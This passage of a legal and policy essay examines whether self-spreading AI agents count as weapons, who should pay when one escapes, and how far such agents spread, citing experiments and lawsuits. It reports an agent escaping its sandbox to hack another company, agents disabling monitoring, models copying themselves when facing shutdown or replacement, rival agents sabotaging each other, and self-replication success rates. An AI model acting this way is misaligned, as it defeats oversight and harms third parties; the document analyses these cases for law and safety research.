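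The Dutch government raised a similar objection during UN talks on cyber security. Kaminska and colleagues quote its warning that cyber operations which act and develop independently are outside their initiators' control once launched, so nobody can ensure that they comply with international law. Kaminska and colleagues thought at the time that worries about AI-enabled attacks were overhyped, because ordinary automation served most attackers well enough. But their own argument that a worm's design determines its use strengthens the objection, because that is much less true of an AI agent. The same agent may behave quite differently in two networks.

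The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* reports that some legal scholars at a workshop found AI capabilities hard to understand and their future versions hard to predict. These scholars wanted their colleagues to revisit legal conclusions as the technology changes.

One reply is that soldiers also decide what to do after they arrive, and nobody calls an infantry company indiscriminate by nature. The law judges its commander on the information reasonably available when giving the order. But the comparison is limited, because each soldier has a personal duty to obey the law and can face trial for breaking it. Wood himself insists that a weapon is not an agent in this sense and that responsibility rests with the person who deployed it. Someone who launches an AI agent would therefore have to answer for all of its decisions, including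 any they had not foreseen.

Wood argues more convincingly that chance in a weapon's behaviour makes it harder to predict but not completely unpredictable. People can test the weapon, restrict it and reserve it for missions where mistakes would do little harm, so a less predictable weapon has fewer lawful uses. Lawyers also have some experience reviewing cyber weapons that evolve, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* suggests that these existing reviews can help to show when a learning system needs a fresh review.

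This is sound but incomplete, because the error rate a commander can accept depends on how many decisions the weapon will make. Suppose an agent wrongly treats one civilian computer in 1,000 as a military target. On a closed network with 50 civilian computers, it would probably damage none of them, since the expected number is 0.05. If copies of the agent reached 100,000 civilian computers, about as many machines as Stuxnet reached, they would damage about 100. To keep the expected number at 0.05 across 100,000 computers, the error rate would have to be one in two million.

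The errors would probably cluster, because copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. If the agent mistook one kind of hospital system for a military one, its copies might attack that system wherever they found it. The average could still be 100 damaged computers per release, with none in most releases and thousands in a few.

The most practical reply is to keep a fixed condition for the destructive step and check it outside the AI model. The agent could find its own way through a network, but an ordinary program would block the destructive step unless the condition was met. A reviewer could test that program much as Stuxnet's makers could test theirs, and the agent's judgement would affect the route but not the final damage.

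This works only if the agent cannot do damage without the payload. Stuxnet's makers could separate spreading from sabotage because each part of the program did a narrow job. An AI agent with a command line can delete files or shut down a service with the same tools it uses to inspect a system, and it might do so just because they interfered with its task. Its user would have to restrict those tools as well as the payload before claiming that the agent was as discriminating as Stuxnet.

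## The case for liability, and the doubt that AI agents are weapons at all

In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its sandbox, a supposedly isolated test environment, and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. It used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). There was no armed conflict, and the agent acted on its own.

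People who favour liability expect most escapes to be peacetime accidents like OpenAI's, because companies sell AI agents mainly for office work and programming. Humanitarian law does not cover such accidents. Afterwards, the victim needs somebody to give a warning, help clean the servers and pay for the damage, and courts have divided up duties like these for centuries. Liability also doesn't require a government to predict which agents will escape, because a company that expects to pay for harm has its own reason to look for the danger.

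### What makes something a weapon

No treaty on humanitarian law gives a general definition of a weapon. Some national laws define weapons by their physical mechanism. American law, for example, defines firearms partly by their ability to "expel a projectile by the action of an explosive", which an AI agent cannot do.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that whether something is a weapon should depend on its purpose and effect, as it does in humanitarian law. They think computer code can be a weapon, and that a small model that guides cheap drones may matter more than a huge one doing harmless work. They mainly criticize American export policy, which has measured a model's danger by the computing power that goes into it.

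Under their definition, an AI system is weaponised if somebody intentionally uses it to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or to give material help with either. It also counts as weaponised if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do these things, whatever its developer intended. They include capability because intent is hard to prove and because a regulator who waits for evidence of it will act too late to prevent harm. A crop-monitoring model that would need heavy retraining to recognise military targets does not count.

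The table applies three tests to agents and worms.

| Is it a weapon? | By physical mechanism | By intended use | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worm that a state builds to sabotage a plant | No | Yes | Yes |
| A general-purpose agent that an army sends to wreck a network | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same agent when it breaks into a company during a test | No | No | Yes |

The capability test would have made OpenAI's agent a weapon even when it was only fixing bugs. It would also cover the agents that software companies use to find flaws in their own products before criminals do. The test may be a sensible trigger for an export licence or a safety test, which is how Gupta and Reddie want to use it, but it would define nearly every leading general-purpose model as a weapon. Elsewhere in the paper they write that a model becomes a weapon through "intentional development, modification, or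 deployment" for military effects, which is narrower and fits humanitarian law better. A test based only on effects would be worse than either, because nobody could classify an agent until it had done the damage, which is too late for a weapons review.

Intended use is the most workable test of whether an AI agent is a weapon. An agent becomes one only when somebody builds, adapts or sends it to do damage. A state that does this should review the agent together with its tools and instructions, even if the same model also has ordinary uses such as writing emails. A general-purpose agent that does unintended harm is a dangerous product. Calling it a weapon would change little in peacetime, because Article 36 requires states, not private companies, to review weapons.

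Suppose that during a war an army tells an agent to find spare parts, and the agent disables a hospital's network while looking for them. The patients suffer as they would from an attack, but nobody directed an attack at anything, so the rules on distinction and proportionality may not apply. Additional Protocol I does require "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which probably covers careless use of an agent. But that requirement is vague and gives the hospital no clear way to get compensation, a gap that liability would fill.

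### The mines in the Corfu Channel

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The explosions killed at least 44 sailors and damaged one of the ships, the *Saumarez*, beyond repair. Britain suspected Yugoslavia of laying the mines but could not prove it.

Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. The judges held Albania responsible by 11 votes to 5 (*Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, 1949). According to a summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, they inferred from circumstantial evidence that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge, and concluded that Albania should have warned the ships.

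The Court based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war", on the freedom of shipping, and on every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm foreign states. It did not rely on the Hague Convention of 1907, because that applied in wartime. Under this duty, a state could owe compensation for harm done by a weapon even without proof that it had laid the weapon.

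This would be useful when an AI agent's origin is unclear, because a state that knows a runaway agent is operating from computers on its territory might owe other states a warning, whoever released the agent. But the duty depends on knowledge, and the Court refused to presume that a government knows everything that happens within its borders. Albania had lookout posts along a narrow strait, whereas a government could much more easily overlook an agent on a rented server.

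The Court ruled against Britain on one point. In November 1946 the British navy swept the strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to collect evidence, and the Court unanimously held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. The victim of a runaway agent faces a similar limit. The victim may remove the agent from its own computers but generally may not break into someone else's to delete copies there, so it has to depend on the people who control those computers.

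In December 1949 the Court awarded Britain £843,947, about $2.4 million at the time. Only £50,048 was for the dead and injured, and the rest was for the ships. Albania refused to pay. In the 1990s, after Albania's communist government had fallen, the two governments settled for $2 million, with no allowance for nearly half a century of inflation.

### Who clears up after a war

Protocol V to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which states adopted in 2003, deals with shells, bombs and grenades that failed to explode or that armies left behind. It leaves out mines, which have their own rules. The 1907 convention told each state to remove its own mines, but Protocol V divides the work mainly according to who controls the land:

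- whoever controls the land must mark the remnants and clear or destroy them after active fighting ends;
- a force that fired the weapons but does not control the land must help, where feasible, with money, equipment or experts;
- armies must record what they fired and where, as far as practicable, and pass on the information afterwards.

The advantage of this rule is that clearance can start before anyone has established who fired the shell. A similar rule for AI agents would require network owners to clean their own machines, and the agent's user to pay part of the cost and hand over its logs and a description of the agent. The records might help more than the money, because an owner who knows which machines an agent contacted can check only those instead of every machine.

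Protocol V gives victims no right to compensation, and it requires the force that fired the weapons only to help where feasible. Its main clearance duties cover only remnants that appear after the Protocol has come into force for the affected state.

### Liability without fault, from reservoirs to robots

In December 1860 water from mill owner John Rylands's new reservoir in Lancashire burst through disused shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Rylands had left the construction to engineers and contractors and did not know the shafts were there. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable anyway. It approved a lower judge's rule that someone who brings onto land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril", so the neighbour did not have to prove that Rylands had been careless.

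The rule suits an agent that escapes a sandbox, because the company has brought something dangerous onto its premises for its own purposes. But English judges have narrowed the rule considerably. It covers only unusual and especially dangerous uses of land, and it excludes personal injury. A defendant can also avoid liability if an outsider caused the escape in a way nobody could have foreseen.

The most important restriction on the rule came in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* in December 1993. Solvent that workers spilled at a tannery had seeped into a borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords found the tannery not liable because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen that kind of damage. A defendant can still be liable for an escape that was not its fault, but only if the kind of harm was foreseeable. A few months later, Australia's highest court went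 further and merged the rule into ordinary negligence.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot excuse harm by saying that nobody can foresee what an AI agent will do. Courts look at whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not exactly how it came about, so on this argument an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. This seems right about hacking, because since July 2026 a developer can hardly call it unforeseeable that a capable agent might leave a weak sandbox and break into someone's servers.

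Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, applies similar reasoning to war in *War Torts* (2016). An autonomous weapon may do something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it deliberately, but if nobody intended it or acted recklessly, a criminal court cannot convict anyone. Crootof proposes that the state using the weapon should pay without proof of fault, much as companies do for unusually dangerous activities. The state benefits from the weapon, can make it safer and can usually afford the damages. Victims would not have to explain why the software failed, which they could rarely find out.

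States have accepted this kind of rule for satellites. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches an object into space is liable for the damage it does on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981. But the two countries were not at war, and the sum was small.

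A rule that covered only autonomous weapons could also encourage armies to use weapons that kill more civilians. In Wood's example of the command centre, the armed drone kills fewer civilians than the bomb. If the attacker had to compensate the drone's victims but not the bomb's, it would have a financial reason to drop the bomb. Crootof's later work avoids this problem by proposing that states pay for civilian harm in war in general, whether or not the attack was lawful. This would be fairer to victims but would place a much greater burden on states.

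### Merck's insurance claim

Merck, one of NotPetya's victims, put its losses at about $1.4 billion, far more than the $870 million Greenberg reported in 2018. It had $1.75 billion of property insurance, but its insurers, including Ace American, refused to pay. They cited an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government, arguing that Russia had released the worm as part of its conflict with Ukraine.

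A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals judges held that the exclusion required some link to military action, so it did not cover a cyber attack on a civilian company supplying accounting software to civilian customers, even if a government was behind it. The insurers still in the case settled in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear it.

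The case shows that a victim can get paid for damage by a state's worm without finding the culprit or proving a breach of humanitarian law. But the judges did not decide whether NotPetya was a weapon. They were interpreting an insurance contract, and American courts generally read unclear exclusions against the insurer that wrote them.

Insurers could respond by writing clearer exclusions. From March 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its members' standalone cyber policies to exclude war and the most damaging state-backed attacks. Insurers had a commercial reason for these exclusions as well as a legal one. A warehouse fire usually affects one customer, but a worm may lead thousands to claim in the same week, so an insurer can't rely on unaffected customers' premiums to cover the claims.

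### What the law now provides for AI agents

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. The victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Blycha and colleagues note that courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective. Courts may also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult.

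The directive would have done little for the main victims of NotPetya. Only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for property or data used exclusively for professional purposes. If an agent deleted someone's family photographs, that person might recover the cost, but Maersk and Hugging Face would have to rely on contracts or national law. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

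Most court rulings so far concern what AI systems tell people. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026). The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that an American court allowed a product liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. These rulings make it harder for companies to blame their software, but none of them involved an agent that broke into somebody else's network.

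Since January 2026, a California statute has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute keeps other defences and does not impose liability without fault.

The first big test may be California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November 2026. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, ignored signs of earlier escapes and misled the public about its safeguards (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and accuses it of unfair competition. OpenAI replies that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

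Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, though a court might count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to change its practices and, as Boone reports, to give up any profits from them, which could cost the company much more.

Criminal law is even less suited to such accidents. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish if no human meant the agent to break in. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026).

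The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules, but there are few precedents on whether the developer or the business using an agent should pay (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Members of Congress and campaigners have proposed several answers, which the table compares with the European directive.

| Law or proposal | Who could have to pay | Must the victim prove fault? |
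|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | No, but the product must be defective |
| Hawley–Murphy bill, US Senate | Developers and users of agents that hack | Yes |
| Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, US House | Developers | No |
| AI LEAD Act, US Congress | Developers, and users who modify or misuse a system | Depends on the claim |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Developers of the most advanced models | No |

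Senator Josh Hawley said his bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). At a Senate hearing the day after Hawley announced the bill, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Representative Lori Trahan's draft would impose strict liability on developers.

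These proposals differ most over who bears the loss when everyone has been careful. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, doubts that negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot remove the risk. The victim of a careful developer gets nothing under a negligence rule, while strict liability makes the developer pay and so gives it a reason to consider whether to release the agent at all, as well as how carefully to test it. Strict liability seems the better rule for agents that hack strangers, who gained nothing from the agent and had no say in its release. However, it would keep some useful agents off the market, especially if their makers could not buy insurance.

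### Users who cannot or will not pay

A court order does little against a user nobody can find, and many people who release agents to do damage will stay anonymous. The American Secretary of State made this point about drifting mines in 1906. Other users will be easy to find but have no money. The Institute for Law & AI warns that victims will go uncompensated if they can recover damages only from small, hostile actors. It proposes making developers, and some of the businesses that deploy their systems, strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure.

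Moving liability to the developer works best if the developer still runs the model and can cut off a dangerous customer. It is harsher on developers of open-weight models, who cannot switch off the copies. A second model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, would exempt a developer from liability if somebody else had "substantially and unforeseeably" altered the model. But people routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a court might well find such changes foreseeable. Such broad liability could end the release of the most capable open-weight models, an outcome that some supporters of liability would welcome but many researchers would regret.

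A compensation fund could pay victims even if nobody identified the user. Companies that receive oil by sea finance international funds that can compensate victims of a tanker spill even if nobody identifies the tanker. Governments could finance a similar fund for runaway agents through a levy on AI developers or cloud companies. This would help victims, but a flat levy would do little to prevent accidents because careful and careless companies would pay the same amount.

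States are also difficult to sue because courts usually give foreign governments immunity. In 2017 an American appeals court threw out a Maryland man's claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on his computer, because part of the wrongdoing had happened abroad. Claims over most state cyber attacks would fail for the same reason. States do sometimes pay large sums, but usually because other states force them to. The UN Security Council made Iraq pay $52.4 billion out of its oil revenue for invading Kuwait, but Russia has paid nothing for NotPetya.

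Some harms are also too large for any company to repay. Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets releases an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 billion of damage, about as much as NotPetya. The expected damage is $10 million. But the company can lose at most $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. If it cared only about its own money, it would refuse to spend $2 million on a safeguard that removed the whole risk.

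Weil has proposed making up the difference through punitive damages in smaller accidents. If the same carelessness has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident, a court could add $90 million to the damages each time one happened. That would raise the company's expected cost by $9 million, to the full $10 million. However, the court would need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, and the method fails if the first accident is the disaster.

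Compulsory insurance is the more familiar remedy. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool if an accident exceeds that coverage. Together, the two provide roughly $16 billion. In return, the law caps the operators' liability. An insurer with billions at stake would inspect an AI company's sandboxes before covering it. However, a nuclear accident normally happens at one plant, but copies of an agent could do damage in thousands of places at once. Lloyd's wanted to exclude this kind of risk from its policies.

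Lawmakers can also put duties on developers before any harm occurs. A Senate draft from September 2026 would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block a release goes well beyond liability and comes close to prohibition. People who support it accept that the threat of having to pay damages is not enough for the worst cases.

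Heavy liability may also discourage companies from warning anyone. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own reports that agents disabled its monitoring, and other companies will have noticed. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately but did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. Legislators could reduce penalties for companies that warn victims promptly and increase them for those that don't. Victims would still receive full compensation and would hear about the escape in time to disconnect their machines.

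## Whether an AI agent's spread and choice of targets can be foreseen

To release a self-spreading agent lawfully, a user needs to forecast how many machines it will reach and what it will do to them. Those who would judge each use separately assume that someone can make both forecasts well enough for a commander to weigh the harm, while those who favor prohibition assume that nobody can put an upper limit on the spread in advance. The evidence so far suggests that a user can set such a limit on a closed network but not on the internet. There is much less evidence about which targets an agent would choose.

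All of this evidence is recent. In 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks that an agent would have to master to copy itself and survive. They concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly. By the middle of 2026, two research groups had observed agents breaking into machines and copying themselves from one to the next.

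### Fixed and run-time attack logic

An ordinary worm breaks in using a fixed set of methods that its author chose before releasing it. WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched months earlier, and patched computers were safe from that method. A fixed set of methods also makes the spread easier to forecast, because anyone who knows which flaw a worm uses can scan the internet for machines that still have it. The number of those machines is a rough upper limit on the spread.

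*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this "encoded logic" with "generated logic". An agent with generated logic examines each machine it finds, works out an attack for it, and tries something else if the attack fails. It may enter one computer through a software flaw and the next through a badly chosen password.

This is why patching one flaw no longer stops the spread. If a machine has five weaknesses and an agent has a 30 per cent chance of exploiting each, the agent has an 83 per cent chance of getting in. Repairing one weakness lowers that chance only to 76 per cent, but it would keep out a worm that depended on that weakness.

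The forecaster also can no longer put an upper limit on the number of machines at risk. Every machine with a weakness that the agent's model can find and use is now at risk, and a scan cannot count these machines because their number depends on the model's skill as well as on the machines themselves.

The number of vulnerable machines can also grow after release. Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after their model's training had ended. They gave the agent access to public notices about these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. A user who counted vulnerable machines on the day of release would miss any flaws published the following week.

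### Fifteen releases on a closed network

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each machine had at least one real-world weakness. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released a worm and left it alone for seven days. The worm was driven by an open-weight model from 2025 that was small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

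On average, the worm correctly identified the weakness on 31.3 machines, took full control of 23.1 and started working copies of itself on 20.4. The longest line of descent averaged about five generations and reached seven in two runs.

These totals were fairly steady. The researchers give the number of machines with copies as 20.4 plus or minus 3.2, so someone who had watched the first ten runs could have forecast the eleventh fairly well. The totals were steady even though only 44 per cent of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most of the failures came from mistakes in the code that the agent wrote. Copies kept returning to machines that others had failed to enter, and much of the random variation averaged out over hundreds of attempts.

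This result gives some support to the case for judging each use. An agent can be erratic at every step and still produce a predictable total, much as an insurer can predict the number of house fires in a city without knowing which houses will burn.

However, much of the predictability came from the closed network, which limited the worm to 33 machines. Counting the original agent, an average run ended with 21.4 agents, and together they had made 20.4 copies, or 0.95 each. This figure is a poor estimate of the reproduction number, R, because the average is below 1 in any outbreak that has stopped, even if the worm stopped only because it had taken every machine. Every agent except the first has exactly one parent, so there is always one fewer copy than there are agents.

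Counting generations gives a better estimate of R. If R had stayed constant, a value of about 1.5 would have produced 21 agents after five generations. It was probably higher at first and then fell as the easy targets ran out. If R had been below 1 from the start, many of the runs should have died out after a copy or two, and the totals would not have clustered around 20. So the worm could almost certainly grow until something external limited it.

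In the experiment, the number of copies rose in roughly a straight line and then flattened, and the worm took about five days to reach half the network. The simplest model of an outbreak assumes instead that every copy spreads at the same rate, so the total rises ever faster. Fitting this model to the first two days would have predicted far too much spread by the end of the week. A forecast therefore has to account for the time each attack takes and for copies competing for the same targets, as well as for R.

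The worm could also rewrite its own code after taking over a machine, so the researchers didn't trust its logs and checked each machine directly for signs of a working copy. A state that released such a worm into an enemy's network could not check machines this way. After several generations, the worm might also differ somewhat from the version the state had tested.

Fifteen runs are too few to rule out rare disasters. If an outcome never occurs in 15 independent runs, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 18 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 runs. At seven days each, they would take 57 years on one test network, or almost two years on 30 networks at once.

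### Success rates from Palisade and Fudan

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities, measured how often different models could break into a machine and copy an AI system onto it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests on the new machine. The table gives the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused to take part.

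| Model | Runs without a refusal | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B (open-weight) | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (open-weight) | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
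| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, because their developers keep the model files on their own servers. These models copied an open-weight Qwen model instead. An outbreak that began with Claude Opus 4.6 would have continued with a weaker attacker.

Copies of the largest Qwen model could themselves carry out attacks, with a success rate of 9 per cent at the second step and 6 per cent at the third. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B passed through three target machines in three countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it a single instruction at the start and ended the test after the third machine.

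A success rate of 6 per cent gives an R of 0.06 only if each copy attacks one machine. If each copy can try n similar machines, R is about n times the success rate. R therefore passes 1 when each copy tries 17 machines at a 6 per cent success rate, or four at 33 per cent. A forecaster would need to know how many machines each copy will find and have time to attack, which Palisade did not try to measure.

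The rates also change between models. The success rate on the same task rose from 6 per cent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 per cent with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. If everything else stayed the same, R would rise about fourteenfold. A lawyer who had approved an agent based on tests with the older model would have to repeat the review after the upgrade.

An agent may also refuse an order. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. Refusals are welcome, but a user who can't tell whether an agent will obey can't easily predict the consequences of giving the order.

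Some older evidence suggests that an AI system's general ability predicts whether it can copy itself. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 AI systems ten times each. Eleven set up a working copy of themselves on another machine at least once. The success rate rose from 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves) to 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. Only models that scored above a certain level on a general test of ability succeeded.

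This was an easier task than Palisade's, because the researchers had already given the systems access to the target. If the relationship held for harder tasks, a user could estimate an agent's R from a public benchmark. But in Palisade's tests the best open-weight model, with 27 billion parameters, beat one with 122 billion. The samples were small enough that chance could explain the difference, and the two models ran inside different software. Even so, model size is too crude a guide to support a promise to a reviewing lawyer.

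### Small models on household devices

Large models need expensive processors, which limits where their copies can run. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, which develops Claude, warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that this limit may soon disappear. They said that small models might be months away from being able to copy themselves across devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes.

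They tested the parts separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware they tried. In another test, they divided a model with 26 billion parameters among 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The model ran, but produced only 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour.

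Finally, they placed a worm on one machine in a simulated network of eight and told it to spread. Only one of the open-weight models they tested, the much larger GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. If small models keep improving at the same pace, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman call this forecast a rough estimate.

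Critics objected to almost every part of the experiment. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, called it "engineered to succeed". The researchers had told the programs to spread, the target machines required no password, and the model directing the worm ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it. Zhou and Freeman disclosed these limits themselves and describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. Kurtzer is right that nobody has yet shown a small model spreading by itself from one oven to another.

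When small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This matters for forecasting even if the warning turns out to be premature, because the formula for the total size of an outbreak assumes that R stays the same from round to round. If a worm's R started at 0.8 and rose in proportion to this success rate, it could reach about 1.5. A tester who watched only the first generation would expect the outbreak to die out, but it would begin to grow once R passed 1.

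Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over a period of days. Slow spread gives defenders more time, but it doesn't make the total easier to predict. If the number doubled every three days, one copy would become about a million after 60 days. If it doubled every four days, there would be about 33,000, so a one-day error in the doubling time changes the 60-day forecast by a factor of 32. Anthropic wants people to make devices harder to infect, but also to prepare for a world where such replicators are "here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

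### Behaviour nobody asked for

In the experiments on spread described so far, somebody told the agent to copy itself. A user who gives that order has decided to release a self-spreading program and can expect a reviewer to ask how far it will spread. The use of an agent is harder to judge if the agent starts to spread or attack during ordinary work, because nobody has made a decision to attack that a lawyer could review.

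Pan and colleagues also gave some systems an unrelated task and let them discover that a person intended to shut them down. In some trials, the system copied itself to another machine without instruction. Air and colleagues cite two similar findings by others. In one, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a computer cluster. In the other, leading models sometimes tried to copy themselves to an outside server after learning that somebody planned to replace them.

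Researchers built these situations to see whether the behaviour would appear at all, so the results are weak evidence of how often it happens in an office. OpenAI's agent also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July 2026 without being asked to.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the clearest experiment on unrequested attacks. The researchers gave several agents access to the same computer system and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, though only one version could end up in use. None of the agents knew at first that the others existed. Machine's *Anthropic agents launch "turf wars" and get locked into "conflict loops"* (2026) reports that they were fighting within four hours of noticing one another, after concluding that rivals were interfering on purpose.

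The agents stopped each other's programs and took away each other's access to the system. Some wrote code that copied itself so that rivals could not remove it. Nobody had told them to attack anything or write self-copying code. All the agents in a given run used the same model with the same safety training.

According to 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃* (2026), a Chinese press report on the study, Anthropic ran this experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the runs ended in a truce, in which the agents removed their hostile code, apologised and asked for a human to step in. At that rate, a company that started 1,000 such jobs would still expect about 20 to end some other way, and even the agents that reached a truce had first done damage.

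An agent's behaviour can be foreseeable even if nobody requested it. All the models in the study reacted to interference in nearly the same way, and after 120 runs Anthropic could quantify the outcome. Anyone who now gives several agents incompatible tasks on one system has fair warning, which may be enough for liability.

A commander needs to estimate the harm from a particular attack, and 120 runs of a programming dispute do not show how much harm an agent would do inside a foreign power company. The shared reaction also supports the worry that copies of one model will make the same mistakes. Those mistakes would not average out as the failed attempts did in Toronto.

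### From the laboratory to the internet

The test networks were much easier to attack than most real ones. The researchers planted a weakness in every machine on the Toronto network, and none of the machines had antivirus software or an active firewall. Every machine could also reach every other, whereas companies often divide their networks so that an intruder in one part can't easily enter the rest. Palisade's targets each had one simple flaw and no further defences.

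In Guan and colleagues' main runs, all copies of the worm used a shared pool of processors that was already running the model. This probably made the worm faster, because the copies didn't have to set up their own. In a separate test with real processors, the full set-up succeeded in about 69 per cent of 32 attempts. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding and used a small model that was already behind the best available.

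These limits affect both forecasts. Testing on an undefended network makes the spread look larger and more predictable than it would be among well-kept machines. The 15 Toronto runs all used the same network design, with the same 33 weaknesses. A real attacker releases a worm once, into a network that nobody has fully mapped, while its owners are changing it and trying to stop the intruder.

Some security experts doubt that large models will spread on their own. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. One of them, Watkins, thought it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, and expected criminals using AI agents to speed up their existing work to be a more immediate problem.

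The essay *Personality self replicators*, on the Alignment Forum, describes how an agent could spread without copying a large model. Some agents consist of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, that tell a model how to behave. Such an agent could copy only these files and use whatever model is available at its destination. A 200-gigabyte model is about four million times as large. But the agent would then depend on someone else's model, and if a company provides that model, it may notice the agent. The objection about size is therefore stronger for agents that must copy a large model than for those that copy a small one or use someone else's.

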